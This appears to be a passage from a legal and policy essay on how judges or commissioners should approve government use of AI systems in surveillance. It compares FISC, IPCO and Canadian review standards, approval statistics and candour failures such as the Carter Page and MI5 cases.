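One objection to having judges approve anything as broad as a tasking is that it doesn't use their skill in applying law to facts about a particular person. When they approve a programme, they must decide whether a set of rules will work well for thousands of people they know nothing about. That is normally a job for legislators or regulators, who can consult the public and lose their posts if voters dislike the result. A judge who has spent weeks improving an agency's rules may also be reluctant to admit later that the rules were bad.

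The FISC's refusal in February 2025 gives this objection some support, since the judge was in effect editing the agencies' rules. But the higher standard for Americans came from FISA, so the judge was checking those rules against a law Congress had passed, as courts often do with government regulations. The objection is stronger where the statute is vague. If a law said only that AI taskings must be "appropriate", the judge would have to invent the policy. A legislature can avoid much of this by writing the main limits itself, such as a ban on the ministry using political donations to select suspects.

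However, approving each action separately can miss harm that appears only across many cases. Suppose the ministry sends judges 300 files, each with a one-in-ten chance of naming an innocent person. Each judge might reasonably approve a home search based on a file, yet the police would search the homes of about 30 innocent people. Or suppose the government's supporters also burned cars, but the ministry had the system look only for organizers among its opponents. Every file could be accurate, and a judge who saw only one would not know about the bias.

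Judges who review programmes have found problems that an application about one target would probably not have revealed. The FISC judge who renewed Section 702 in March 2026 raised concerns about the tools that several agencies use to filter the collected data. The Canadian Commissioner noticed that CSIS had rarely searched one foreign dataset in five years, which weakened its claim that the dataset was likely to be useful.

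A programme review can miss systemic harm too, if nobody measures it. When Americans write to a foreign target, their messages enter the Section 702 databases. The intelligence agencies say they have been unable to estimate accurately how often this happens, and the FISC has approved the programme year after year without an accurate estimate.

For the example request, a judge could first approve a trial on a small sample of the records, with no names going to the police. The ministry would report how many people the system flagged. The judge's own staff would check some of the files by hand for journalists, medics and peaceful marchers, and could also check whether the flagged people came mostly from one party. The ministry should not do the check on party, because it would need a list of people's political loyalties.

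## How closely the approver examines the request

A judge who must approve an AI tasking could show deference, accepting the minister's reasoning unless it is absurd. Under merits review, the other extreme, the judge decides afresh whether the tasking is justified. Most surveillance law falls between the two. Two judges with the same file could reach opposite results if the law gave them different tests.

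### The dispute over the British test

Section 23 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the Judicial Commissioner to review the minister's conclusions on necessity and proportionality using the principles of judicial review, which British courts apply when checking whether public bodies have acted lawfully. The Commissioner must review those conclusions carefully enough to meet the privacy duties in section 2.

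British courts use more than one standard in judicial review. Under the traditional one, they overturn a decision only if it is so unreasonable that no reasonable authority could have made it. This standard comes from a 1947 case in which the court upheld the Wednesbury council's ban on children attending cinemas on Sundays. When a decision interferes with human rights, courts usually examine it more closely and ask whether the interference is proportionate.

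While Parliament debated the Act, lawyers disagreed about which standard it meant. *Hybrid institutions in the national security constitution* (Scott, 2019) describes the argument for a strict standard, which relied mainly on a 2006 Court of Appeal ruling about control orders. These orders placed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects. The court held that a judge reviewing a control order had to assess independently whether the legal requirements were met.

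Scott found this reading attractive but doubtful. Control orders restrict liberty so severely that suspects have a right to a fair hearing, and the European Court of Human Rights had never ruled that the same right applies to interception. Going by the Act's wording, he thought a Commissioner would ask only whether the minister's conclusion was reasonable. That test would have been weaker than an older rule for some police surveillance, which required a commissioner to find reasonable grounds to believe that the legal requirements were met.

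IPCO (2018) settled the matter in practice with an advisory notice on 8 March 2018, before the double lock took effect. Where a warrant affects fundamental rights, the Commissioners would not use the Wednesbury test, because it "would not provide the requisite independent safeguard". They would ask four questions instead, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Regulator takes tougher line than expected on surveillance warrants*:

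- Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
- Is the measure rationally connected to that aim?
- Would a less intrusive measure do?
- Does the measure strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests, given how severe the consequences are?

David Anderson, the former reviewer of terrorism legislation, told Computer Weekly that IPCO had "planted a flag on the government's lawn". But its Commissioners allow ministers "a very wide margin of judgment" on foreign policy and national security aims, and they spend less time on routine renewals than on new or controversial techniques. Scott calls their role subordinate because they review the minister's decision instead of making their own.

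The notice is also a weak basis for a strict test. IPCO describes it as a guide that does not bind the Commissioners, and Scott points out that it leaves unclear which warrants affect fundamental rights. A law on AI taskings should include the four questions itself, so that a later approver could not quietly return to the weaker test.

### The American and Canadian tests

Under Title I of FISA, the judge independently decides whether there is probable cause. The judge cannot find that a US person is a foreign agent solely because of activities that the First Amendment protects, such as speech and peaceful protest.

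A senior official must also certify that the government is seeking foreign intelligence and could not reasonably get it by normal investigative techniques. The judge checks that the application contains this certification. If the target is a US person, the judge can also reject the certification, but only if it is "clearly erroneous", which generally means that the court is firmly convinced someone made a mistake. So although the FISC decides for itself who the target is, it mostly accepts the government's claim that the surveillance is needed.

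Under Section 702, the judge reviews the agencies' rules but not their choice of targets. The judge checks the officials' certification only to confirm that it contains all the required statements.

Under Canada's reasonableness test, the Intelligence Commissioner can approve a practice despite having doubts about it. The Communications Security Establishment may not target Canadians, but its staff may target someone if they have reasonable grounds to believe the person is foreign. In 2025 the Commissioner questioned whether the agency's argument for this threshold reflected the purpose of the ban, but found the approach reasonable because of the steps staff take in practice, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner. A judge deciding afresh might have demanded stronger evidence.

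The Commissioner can record such doubts as "remarks", which do not affect the approval. The Commissioner made 33 in 2025. Because of earlier remarks, the agency now tells its minister that it "will", rather than "may", pick up information about Canadians by accident.

The Canadian test is stricter when the minister has given no reasons. In papers for one 2025 case, the security service, CSIS, raised the possibility that its staff could infringe constitutional rights if a court might later find the infringement justified. The minister had not addressed this. The Commissioner expected CSIS to keep its view that its staff may not infringe those rights, and to present a detailed case if it wanted to change it.

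A test of written reasons can reward good drafting, though, and an AI system can draft a justified, transparent and intelligible argument for almost anything in seconds. A judge reviewing an AI tasking should therefore also check the facts behind the reasons.

### Should the judge defer to the minister?

One argument for deference is that ministers and their officials know more about security threats than judges do. Scott notes that judges mostly learn about national security from the cases they happen to hear. Specialist approvers can narrow this gap. IPCO, for example, briefs its Commissioners as new issues arise and holds quarterly meetings for them on threats, technology and law. A minister who understands terrorism also does not necessarily know more than a judge about how often an AI system accuses the wrong person.

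Democratic responsibility is another reason for the judge to defer to the minister. If the government fails to stop an attack, voters can remove the minister but not the judge. But voters cannot easily punish a minister for a bad decision that stays secret. The argument is weakest when the tasking could expose the government's opponents, because the minister may benefit and the opponents may lose the next election as a result.

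A minister may also know secret facts that are missing from the judge's file. In Canada, the Commissioner is not entitled to see Cabinet confidences, the secret records of ministers' collective discussions, even if the minister relied on them. The Commissioner regards this as a defect because nobody can fully assess a decision without seeing the documents behind it. A better solution is to show the judge the documents. Senior British judges can already see secret material without security vetting.

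The main argument for merits review is that a deferential judge may just repeat the first decision. Suppose the ministry's application leaves out an easier way to find the organizers. The minister does not notice, and the judge, who has the same papers, finds the minister's conclusion reasonable. Both have signed, but only the minister has really made a decision. Scott feared that a weak reading of section 23 would give ministers' decisions "a veneer of independence" and change little.

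A second reader can still catch errors that the first one missed, and a minister who expects a judge to read the reasons may take more care over them. Merits review, in which the judge decides the whole request again, could even weaken the first lock, since a busy minister might then sign anything. A judge who took full responsibility for the decision might also fear being blamed for an attack and become less willing to refuse.

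How closely the judge examines a request should depend on the issue. The judge should usually defer to the minister on how dangerous the violence is and how urgently the police need to stop it. But the judge should decide independently how accurate the AI system is, whether a less intrusive search would work, and whether the tasking would single out the government's opponents. These are questions of fact or fairness on which the minister's view deserves no special weight.

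### The example request under three tests

Suppose the ministry asks to merge tax, travel and location records for the whole adult population. The police have video of several cars burning but have identified few of the people involved. The ministry says the violence is getting worse.

Under an irrationality test, the judge would probably approve. The violence is real, the records could help identify organizers, and a reasonable minister could think the search worthwhile. The judge would refuse if the plan made no sense, for example if tests showed that the system did no better than chance. Courts in judicial review also reject decisions made for an improper purpose, so proof that the ministry really wanted to map the opposition would be enough to refuse, though the application is unlikely to include such proof.

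Under a proportionality test, the judge would probably refuse. Stopping the violence is important enough to justify some intrusion, and location records are clearly connected to it. But people's charitable gifts are only weakly connected, and the ministry could start with phones near the burning cars. The search would also expose millions of people to suspicion to find a few hundred. A judge making a fresh decision would probably refuse for the same reasons.

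Suppose the ministry returns with a narrower plan. It will search only for phones that were close to at least two burning cars, and then check when their owners arrived in the city. This plan easily passes the irrationality test. A judge applying the proportionality test would probably approve it too, after giving weight to the minister's view that the violence is getting worse.

A judge making a fresh decision might still refuse, thinking that the protests are fading and that detectives should spend another two weeks on the video. The judge may be right, but more people could get hurt if the judge is wrong, and ministers normally answer to the public for this kind of police decision.

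For most AI taskings, then, proportionality is the better test. It would block the ministry's first plan without making the judge run the police investigation. If the search would mainly affect the government's critics, the judge should be less willing to accept the minister's view of the danger and should ask to see the evidence for it.

For bulk hacking warrants in Britain, section 179 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the Commissioner to review each purpose for which staff may examine the material, as well as the warrant as a whole. A similar rule would also help here. The ministry would have to list every use it planned for the results, and a judge could accept "identify who set fire to the cars" but reject "understand the protest movement".

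### What the judge must know about the AI system

A judge cannot apply the proportionality test without knowing how accurate the system is. Suppose the country has 20 million adults, 200 of whom organized the violence, and the system flags 95% of the organizers and one in 1,000 of the other adults. It would flag 190 organizers and about 20,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 of those flagged would be an organizer.

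The narrower search could do much better. Suppose it covers 5,000 people, including 150 of the organizers. These people are harder to tell apart, so the system wrongly flags one in 100 innocent people. It would still flag about 140 organizers and only about 50 others. The ministry would miss some organizers who stayed away from the fires, but roughly three in four of the people it flagged would be organizers.

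In 2026 Britain's Divisional Court upheld police use of live facial recognition because clear safeguards and proportionality requirements governed it, according to New Law Journal's *Courts tighten scrutiny of AI and public power* (2026). As well as confirming that clear rules exist, a judge approving a particular tasking needs to know whether the system is good enough for that job.

The *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025), from IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, lists questions about AI models, mainly those that learn from data, and arranges them by the four stages of a model's life. The panel stresses that the questions have no right or wrong answers. The aid is neither the legal test of proportionality nor IPCO policy, and the panel advises the Commissioners but cannot bind them.

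**Concept.** The judge should ask why the ministry needs AI at all. The panel suggests asking why the past is a good guide to future behaviour and why a system based on fixed rules would not be enough. The ministry might not need an AI ranking to find phones that were near two burning cars. The judge should also ask what happens to people the system wrongly flags and which biases are unavoidable. Training a model on more intrusive data can sometimes make its later use less intrusive. For example, a model trained on detailed records of past rioters might later need only location data.

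On the system's development, the approver would ask where the training and test data came from and who labelled it. If the ministry trained the system on people arrested at earlier protests, it may have learned whom the police tend to arrest instead of who organizes violence. The panel also recommends checking whether outside suppliers can vouch for their data, which matters because the ministry would buy the location records from brokers.

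The panel asks whether the new task matches the conditions in which the developers tested the system. A model that worked well on football riots might fail at political marches, where peaceful organizers also travel early and meet often. The panel also asks whether staff can halt the work between stages. For example, the ministry could first count the suspicious phones and attach names only if the number was plausible. The judge should also check that staff have enough time to examine the results, since a few analysts could not carefully read hundreds of long files overnight.

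**Exploitation.** Who will receive the results, and will the results pass straight into another AI system? If the ministry's list went into a border control system, people on it could face questioning at airports because of an error no human had checked. Records of those stops might then become training data and make the original error look like a good prediction.

A judge could reuse some of this work from one tasking to the next. As IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel notes, one concept can lead to several models, and each model can serve several operations. The judge's staff could examine the concept and development once, then rely on those findings until the model or its data changed. The questions about operation and exploitation would need new answers for each tasking.

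This is harder with a general-purpose AI model. Its developer may have trained it on billions of documents and may refuse to disclose them, so the judge could not trace the data behind the model's conclusions. The ministry should have to test the model on past cases where investigators already know who organized the violence, and compare its results with those of a simple search of nearby phones. Without such a test, the judge could not tell whether the model's more intrusive search was any better, and should refuse to approve it.

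## What approval rates show about rubber-stamping

Even when the legal test is demanding, a judge can still approve whatever the government requests. Critics have long called the FISC a rubber stamp because its judges approve almost every request and decide in secret after hearing only the government, and because nobody appeals their approvals. Critics could say the same of Britain's Judicial Commissioners, who refuse very few warrants.

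The lack of appeals makes the other two problems worse. The government can challenge a wrong refusal, but the target of a wrong approval rarely knows about it, so the approval tends to stand.

Even the American appeal court heard only the government's side when it first met in 2002, with twelve senior government lawyers attending. *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Chin, 2021) reports that one of the three judges remarked that a reader of the transcript might think the lower court was the government's adversary. Defendants can challenge FISA evidence that prosecutors plan to use against them, but ODNI counted only six criminal proceedings in 2025 in which the government gave notice that it planned to use such evidence.

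### British refusals

In 2024, Judicial Commissioners considered 6,543 warrants for interception, hacking, bulk collection and bulk personal datasets, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). They refused ten, or about 0.15%. Eight of those were for hacking particular targets' devices, one was for targeted interception and one was for a class of datasets. The Commissioners also refused three of 144 requests to keep legally privileged material, such as a suspect's messages to a lawyer.

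In 93 cases a Commissioner asked for more information before deciding, and most of these applicants won approval by supplying enough information or revising the request. Some of the 93 may have concerned other powers, so Commissioners queried at most 1.4% of the 6,543 warrants. There were around fifteen Commissioners, so each handled an average of more than 400 warrants a year on top of their other work.

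IPCO's record on communications data is a reason not to judge an approver by refusals alone, even though the figures above look bad for the double lock. IPCO staff, not judges, decide most of these requests. In 2024 they made 320,539 decisions and rejected 65 requests, or 0.02%, a lower rate than the judges'. But they sent back 29,129, about one in eleven, for more work.

About a fifth of the reasons staff gave for returning requests were clerical, involving dates, times or a tick-box. But about 30% concerned necessity or proportionality, the central legal requirements. The count of 65 rejections leaves out nearly all of this scrutiny.

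### Two American counts

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts publishes a yearly count of the FISC's decisions. In 2024 the court received 352 applications of all kinds and refused none outright. The table covers only electronic surveillance and physical searches. Its 2025 column uses the Administrative Office's figures as repeated in a letter to Congress by the U.S. Department of Justice (2026).

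| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications | 308 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 228 (74%) | 157 (61%) |
| Modified | 64 (21%) | 82 (32%) |
| Denied in part | 15 (5%) | 15 (6%) |
| Denied in full | 0 | 3 (1%) |
| Undecided at the end of the year | 1 | 0 |

"Modified" means that the judge substantively changed the government's proposed order, for example by shortening it or tightening the minimization rules. In a partial denial, the judge approved some targets, places or methods and refused others. Withdrawals have no separate row. If the government drops an application after the court warns that it will refuse it, the Administrative Office counts it as a denial.

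The court looks much more compliant in the Justice Department's own count. The department filed 254 final applications in 2025 and requested electronic surveillance in 250 of them. It withdrew none of the 250, and the court approved them all, modifying eight.

The two counts differ because the Administrative Office includes changes that the court prompted at the draft stage and drafts that the government then abandoned, while the department counts only what happened to the final versions. The difference between 257 and 254 is three, the same as the number of full denials, so the government probably abandoned all three of those applications as drafts.

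The court changed about 3% of electronic surveillance applications by the department's count, and changed, trimmed or refused 39% of applications for surveillance and searches by the Administrative Office's count. The higher figure is a better guide to the court's influence because most bargaining takes place over drafts.

James Boasberg, who sat on the FISA court from 2014 to 2021 and became its presiding judge, rejected the rubber-stamp charge at a conference in March 2026. He said judges require changes to about 20% of applications (Swift, 2026, *US judge says FISA court not 'rubber stamp' for US intelligence agencies*). A judge might ask how the agency knows that the target, and not his wife, will use a computer. The published figures support Boasberg's account, though he has an interest in defending his old court.

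Even the higher figure is hard to interpret. The Administrative Office counts one modification whether a judge orders one extra report or rewrites the privacy rules. It counts none if the government persuades a judge by adding facts to its application, even if the judge insisted on better evidence.

### Approvals that contain a refusal

Canada's Intelligence Commissioner reviewed 14 authorizations in 2025, approving 13 in full and one in part. Between 2021 and 2025 the Commissioner reviewed 58, refusing one, approving eight in part and attaching conditions to another, according to the Office of the Intelligence Commissioner. So about one in six did not receive full, unconditional approval, though a few different decisions would change that rate a lot.

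Some full approvals also contain limits. In one 2025 case, the papers suggested that the Communications Security Establishment wanted to carry out a wider set of supporting activities than the authorization described. The Commissioner ruled that the authorization did not, and legally could not, cover the additional ones. Yet the statistics list all three of that year's foreign intelligence authorizations as approved.

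The FISC's renewal of Section 702 in March 2026 is a larger example. The American Prospect (2026), citing a New York Times report on the administration's talking points, says the ruling let collection continue but also requires the agencies to "re-engineer the filter tools" they use on the collected data so that the tools comply with the rules on searching for Americans. A tally of approvals would include the ruling but not show this requirement.

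Outsiders cannot tell how serious the problems were because the opinion is secret. *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026) reports that the government missed a legal deadline in September to declassify it. EPIC, a privacy group, says the opinion describes "major compliance problems" and has sued ODNI to obtain it.

### How a strict judge can approve 99%

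Defenders of these systems reply that officials know roughly what a judge will accept, so they drop hopeless requests and fix weak ones before they apply. The judge may therefore have the most influence over requests that officials never submit.

Suppose an agency's staff think of 1,000 surveillance operations in a year, of which 700 are justified and 300 are not. If the judge is strict, staff expect weak requests to be refused, so they drop 200 of the 300 and fix another 92, perhaps by narrowing them or finding better evidence. They misjudge the other eight and send them unchanged. If the judge is lax, staff have no reason to drop or fix weak requests, so they send all 1,000.

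| | Strict judge | Lax judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requests sent | 800 | 1,000 |
| Weak requests among them | 8 | 300 |
| Requests refused | 8 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 99% | 99% |
| Weak requests approved | 0 | 290 |

Both judges approve 99% of requests, but the lax judge lets through 290 unjustified operations. The approval rate therefore cannot distinguish them.

Changes in the approval rate are also hard to interpret. The share of FISC applications granted as proposed fell from 74% in 2024 to 61% in 2025. The judges may have become stricter, or the government may have sent weaker applications or tried more new techniques. IPCO staff rejected 244 communications data requests in 2020 and 65 in 2024, although the number of requests grew by 45%. IPCO believes that applications have generally improved, but the totals are also consistent with its staff having become more lenient.

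A 99% approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping, because officials may screen out weak requests before a judge sees them. That possibility does not prove the judges are strict, and officials will screen their requests only while they expect a judge to refuse the bad ones. If staff go years without seeing a refusal, they may become careless. They may also learn which phrases satisfy the judge and put them into every application, even when the case is weak.

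### Telling the two judges apart

The most direct test for rubber-stamping is to have someone else decide the same cases. In the example, an independent reviewer would find about 29 unjustified requests among 100 that the lax judge approved, and none among 100 that the strict judge approved. The reviewer should argue against each request as a target's lawyer would. The sample should include some refusals so that the reviewer does not know in advance how the judge ruled.

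Real cases would be less clear-cut, because reasonable judges disagree about proportionality. A few different results would not show that the first judge was lax, so the reviewer would need to record whether each disagreement involved a close call or a request that no careful judge should have approved.

If the agency also kept every draft proposal that its lawyers rejected, with their reasons, an inspector could see whether fear of the judge had any effect. A note that "the court will not accept this without evidence that he uses the phone" would support the selection argument. If the lawyers rejected almost nothing, the argument would look much weaker. An agency could invent rejected drafts to make its screening look rigorous, so the inspector should check some of them against emails and other records from the time.

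Changes to the request are stronger evidence against rubber-stamping when they affect what the agency may do. Removing the tax records from the ministry's search for protest organizers would be much stronger evidence than requiring a monthly report.

Errors found after approval can also help show whether judges are rubber-stamping applications, but an inspector has to ask whether the judge could have noticed them. Four FISC judges approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, in an initial application and three renewals. The Justice Department's inspector general later found serious errors and omissions in all four applications. This is strong evidence that judges can approve bad applications, but weaker evidence that these judges were careless, because an application that leaves out important facts can look sound.

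### The refusal of January 2025

In January 2025, the FISC refused to let the FBI use a secret surveillance technique because the law requires probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent is using each of the "facilities or places" under surveillance, and the technique did not meet that requirement. The judge had appointed an outside lawyer to advise on the technique because it raised a new legal question, according to ODNI (2025), which published a redacted version of the opinion that July.

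The government had won an earlier dispute over the same part of the law. In December 2018 the FBI submitted a draft application that depended on a new reading of "facilities". Judge Rosemary Collyer granted the request about fifteen months later, in March 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The public record does not show whether the FBI wanted to use the same technique in both cases. But the two rulings suggest that judges seriously consider whether an application meets the requirement, and decide based on the facts.

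It is unclear how the January refusal was counted in the 2025 statistics. It might be one of the three full denials, a partial denial if the court allowed other surveillance of the same target, or the one application that the court carried over from 2024. In any case, it adds at most one to a yearly total, even though a ruling against a technique could discourage the FBI from requesting it in dozens of later cases. Refusals of new methods therefore deserve more weight than refusals of routine requests.

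An approval rate doesn't show how much surveillance each approval allows. The FISC's approval of the Section 702 certifications in force in 2025 allowed surveillance of about 350,000 targets, but those certifications would be a tiny part of any list of the court's decisions.

### Who argues against the government?

Congress tried to make the court less one-sided after Snowden's leaks. A 2015 law created a panel of outside lawyers with security clearances who can serve as amici curiae, or friends of the court. A judge must appoint one if an application raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds this inappropriate. Since April 2024 a judge must also appoint one when reviewing Section 702 certifications and rules, unless the judge finds that an amicus would be inappropriate or would probably cause undue delay. No judge made either finding in 2024.

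Amici have advised on some questions close to the problem of AI taskings. One was whether the government could use "semi-automated processes" to vet immigrants it did not suspect of anything, according to EPIC's *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*.

Amici appear in few of the surveillance court's cases. The Administrative Office counted seven appointments in 2024, shared among five lawyers, while there were 352 applications in addition to the certifications. Boasberg said he did not write an opinion when he approved an ordinary request to watch one target, so an outsider would have little to examine even if the files became public.

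Chin interviewed six current and former amici, two former FISA judges and three former senior government lawyers. The amici had not seriously delayed intelligence collection but appeared to have had only a limited effect on privacy and civil liberties. The court's secrecy made this hard to assess, and the interviews took place before Congress strengthened the amici's role in 2024. Still, that change mainly affects Section 702 and leaves ordinary applications as one-sided as before.

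Chin therefore proposes a special advocate, a permanent office that would oppose the government before the court. Congress considered and rejected this idea in 2015. Chin's version would also audit applications the court had already approved, providing a second, independent review that approval rates cannot replace.

A permanent advocate has drawbacks. Contested cases take longer, and government lawyers who now volunteer doubts to the judge might become more guarded if an opponent could use those doubts against them. Experience with amici offers only limited reassurance about delay, because they have joined so few cases. An advocate who worked with the same agencies for years might also start to share their outlook.

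For AI taskings, the benefits would probably outweigh these drawbacks. The people with the most to lose from the ministry's search for protest organizers include millions of adults whose records the system would examine, and none of them could speak to the judge. An advocate could argue for the narrower search of phones near the burning cars, which the ministry's lawyers have little reason to suggest.

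The advocate should see every draft and choose which ones to contest. Routine renewals might need only a short reading, while a new method or a tasking aimed at a political movement should always get a full argument. The advocate should also be able to appeal an approval, with the tasking on hold unless lives are at risk. Then judges would know that a higher court could correct them for being too lenient as well as too strict.

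### What an AI approval body should publish

A single approval rate would tell the public almost nothing about a body that approves AI taskings. It should publish at least these figures every year:

- **Outcomes, counted from the first draft.** The body should separate taskings it approved as proposed, changed, approved in part or refused from those that officials withdrew after a warning or for other reasons.
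- **The kind of change.** Removing a dataset, narrowing the purpose or shortening the approval should count separately from new reporting duties and corrections to the wording.
- **People affected.** For each approval, how many people's records could the system search, and how many people did it flag? Otherwise a search of 20 million adults and a search of one suspect's emails would each count as one approval.
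- **New and repeat requests.** A body that approves every renewal but refuses a third of new methods is doing something different from one that approves 90% of both.
- **Opposition.** The body should report how often the advocate contested a tasking or appealed, and what happened.
- **Second readings.** Independent reviewers should decide a random sample again each year. The body should publish how often they disagreed, and how often they thought the original decision was clearly wrong.
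- **Errors found later**, with a separate count of those that the judge could have spotted in the file.

The legislature should not set a target for any of these numbers. A judge who had to refuse 5% of taskings could meet the target by refusing a few harmless ones at the end of the year, and a judge who wanted to look rigorous could add a trivial condition to every approval. The second readings are harder to manipulate this way because other people make the decisions, but the judges should have no say in choosing those people.

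Some officials' likely objection, that the figures could help suspects avoid detection, is a poor reason to hide totals. It can justify withholding the details of a technique, or giving a range where an exact number would identify an operation. The US government classified the number of Section 702 certifications it submitted in 2024 and redacted it from the court statistics. By June 2025 it no longer considered the number secret, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* now includes it.

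## Whether the approver is told the truth

A strict test and a careful judge are of little use if the application is false or incomplete. When a judge hears only the government, no opposing party can point out false statements, and the judge usually sees none of the agency's files. Surveillance law therefore relies on the duty of candour, which requires the applicant to tell the approver every material fact, including those that weaken the application.

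### What candour requires

In one-sided hearings, English courts expect candour from the applicant, who must work out what the absent person would say and put that to the judge. The UK government argued that this rule, which comes from cases about search warrants and the freezing of suspects' assets, did not apply when MI5, the domestic security service, asked a minister for a surveillance warrant. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about the intelligence services, rejected that argument in *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* (2023). It thought full information was especially important because people under surveillance may never learn of it. MI5 does not have to report every slip, but it must disclose serious and longstanding breaches of the safeguards.

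In the example request, candour would require the ministry to disclose much that it might prefer to leave out. Perhaps a trial run flagged several journalists, or a simple search of phones near the burning cars found almost as many organizers as the system did. Perhaps a minister's adviser once asked whether the system could also list opposition party members. The judge would want to know all of this but could not learn it from a well-written application that omitted it.

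### The Carter Page applications

In 2016 the FBI was investigating links between Donald Trump's presidential campaign and Russia. In August its lawyers thought it was a "close call" whether they had probable cause to monitor Carter Page, a former campaign adviser. In September the FBI received reports from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, about Page's alleged dealings with Russian officials. On the basis of these reports, the lawyers concluded that they had probable cause.

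The Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, counted seven significant errors and omissions in the first of the four applications and 17 by the final renewal, according to his Senate testimony, Horowitz's *DOJ OIG FISA Report* (2019). Two of the omissions were especially serious:

- In January 2017 the FBI obtained information from Steele's main source that cast doubt on Steele's reports. The investigators did not pass it to the Justice Department's lawyers, and all three renewals left it out.
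- Another US agency had told the FBI that Page was its approved "operational contact" from 2008 to 2013, and that he had told it about his contacts with Russian intelligence officers. The FBI was using one of those contacts as evidence against him. None of the four applications mentioned the relationship.

An FBI lawyer also altered an email from the other agency to say that Page was not a source, according to Georgetown Law's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC*. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court concluded that the lawyer apparently meant to mislead the FBI agent who swore to the facts. The agent may therefore have sworn to false information in good faith.

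Horowitz found no evidence that the case agents intended to mislead anyone, but he received no satisfactory explanation for the errors. He declined to say whether the court would have refused accurate applications. His team examined more than a million documents and interviewed over 100 witnesses, which no judge could do for an ordinary application.

In December 2019 the court ordered the government to provide information about the lawyer's part in other cases. It also demanded a sworn account of how the FBI would make future applications accurate and complete.

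The Page case was unusual because it involved a presidential campaign, so the inspector general's office checked whether other applications had similar problems. Since 2001, FBI agents have had to keep a Woods File containing a document to support every factual statement in a FISA application, a requirement introduced after the court raised concerns about errors in 75 applications. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) examined 29 applications that the court had approved and found breaches of the procedures in every one.

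The Justice Department told the court about 209 errors in the 29 applications and considered four of them material. Another 209 statements lacked proper support in the files, though the FBI later found some support elsewhere. At least 183 of more than 7,000 applications made between January 2015 and March 2020 had a missing or incomplete file.

Four material errors in 29 applications is less alarming than 17 significant ones in the case of a single target. But the department itself judged which errors were material, and a Woods File is a poor test of candour. It can show that each sentence in an application has a source, but not that the application includes the fact that matters most. The procedures do require agents to check whether the target has ever been an FBI source, but Page's relationship was with a different agency.

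### MI5's "ungoverned spaces"

MI5 stored and analysed data it had collected under warrants in a computer system that the Investigatory Powers Tribunal calls the "technology environment". By law, it had to destroy copies it no longer needed, and the minister could issue a warrant only if satisfied that arrangements for this were in place. From late 2014 there were serious failings in those arrangements. The tribunal's account shows how slowly the news travelled:

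- **January 2016:** An MI5 compliance team found that staff might be keeping data in "ungoverned spaces", against MI5's own policies.
- **October 2018:** MI5's executive board heard that its systems were not handling data as the law required. A board paper warned that the Investigatory Powers Commissioner might refuse to authorize further warrants.
- **November 2018:** MI5's deputy head assured the Home Office, the department responsible for MI5, that the risks were under control and that the Home Secretary did not need a briefing.
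- **31 January 2019:** A week after a board committee decided to tell the Commissioner, the deputy head wrote to him that the work of adapting to the 2016 Act "has gone well so far". The letter also reported that the double lock had not significantly affected operations.
- **27 February 2019:** MI5 briefed the Commissioner about the problem.

The Commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, sent in inspectors within three weeks. On 5 April he ruled that ministers had granted warrants, and judges had approved them, "on an incomplete understanding of the true factual position". He warned that his judges would probably refuse new warrants unless MI5 could show it would handle the data lawfully. By October his inspectors were satisfied with the new arrangements, though MI5 still had old data to delete.

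Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, then took the case to the tribunal. It ruled in January 2023 that successive Home Secretaries had issued unlawful warrants between late 2014 and April 2019. The double lock covered only about the last year of this period. The tribunal refused to cancel the warrants or make MI5 destroy the data, because this would have seriously damaged national security and MI5 had been entitled to collect the material. MI5 was at fault for keeping a small proportion of it too long.

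The tribunal had no evidence that any MI5 officer tried to hide the problem, but MI5's wording partly explains why the Home Office did not understand it. MI5 reported a "compliance risk" to the Home Office from December 2016, and soon rated it "very high". A senior Home Office official testified that he took "risk" to mean something that might go wrong in future. Nobody in the department found out which legal duties MI5 was in danger of breaching. The tribunal held that the Home Secretary had acted irrationally by not making proper enquiries.

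A Canadian judge criticized the same habit in 2020. Canada's security service had labelled plainly illegal activities a "high legal risk", which made breaking the law look like something managers could weigh against the benefits. A ministry seeking approval for an AI tasking might similarly tell the judge that there was "a risk of false matches" when its own trial had already produced thousands.

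The government saw the affair as proof that oversight worked, and the tribunal agreed, because the Commissioner acted quickly and forcefully once he knew. His response is reasonable evidence that he could correct problems but weaker evidence that he could discover them, since his office learned of this one only when MI5 decided to report it, more than four years after it began.

### Agent X

The false statements in the Agent X case were made to courts and inspectors rather than in a warrant application, but the case is still a good test of whether outsiders can detect a falsehood when they are looking for one.

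X was a violent neo-Nazi who worked as an informant for MI5. In June 2020 MI5's head of communications told the BBC journalist Daniel De Simone that X was an agent. This broke MI5's policy of neither confirming nor denying who works for it. In January 2022 the government asked the High Court to stop the BBC from naming X, and a senior MI5 officer testified that MI5 had kept to the policy throughout, according to the Divisional Court's *HM Attorney General v BBC; R (Beth) v Investigatory Powers Tribunal* (2025).

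Special advocates, security-cleared lawyers who act for a side that cannot attend secret hearings, represented the BBC's interests. When they asked MI5 about the claim, it repeated the claim in more detail. It then relied on the same evidence against X's former partner, who was suing MI5 over her treatment.

IPCO's inspectors worked out the truth, and in February 2023 they sent MI5 a draft report to check for factual errors. MI5 "robustly asserted" that the inspectors were wrong, according to IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office*. IPCO asked twice that year for documents to support MI5's claim. The BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case* revealed that IPCO then removed the correct finding from its report because of MI5's false assurances.

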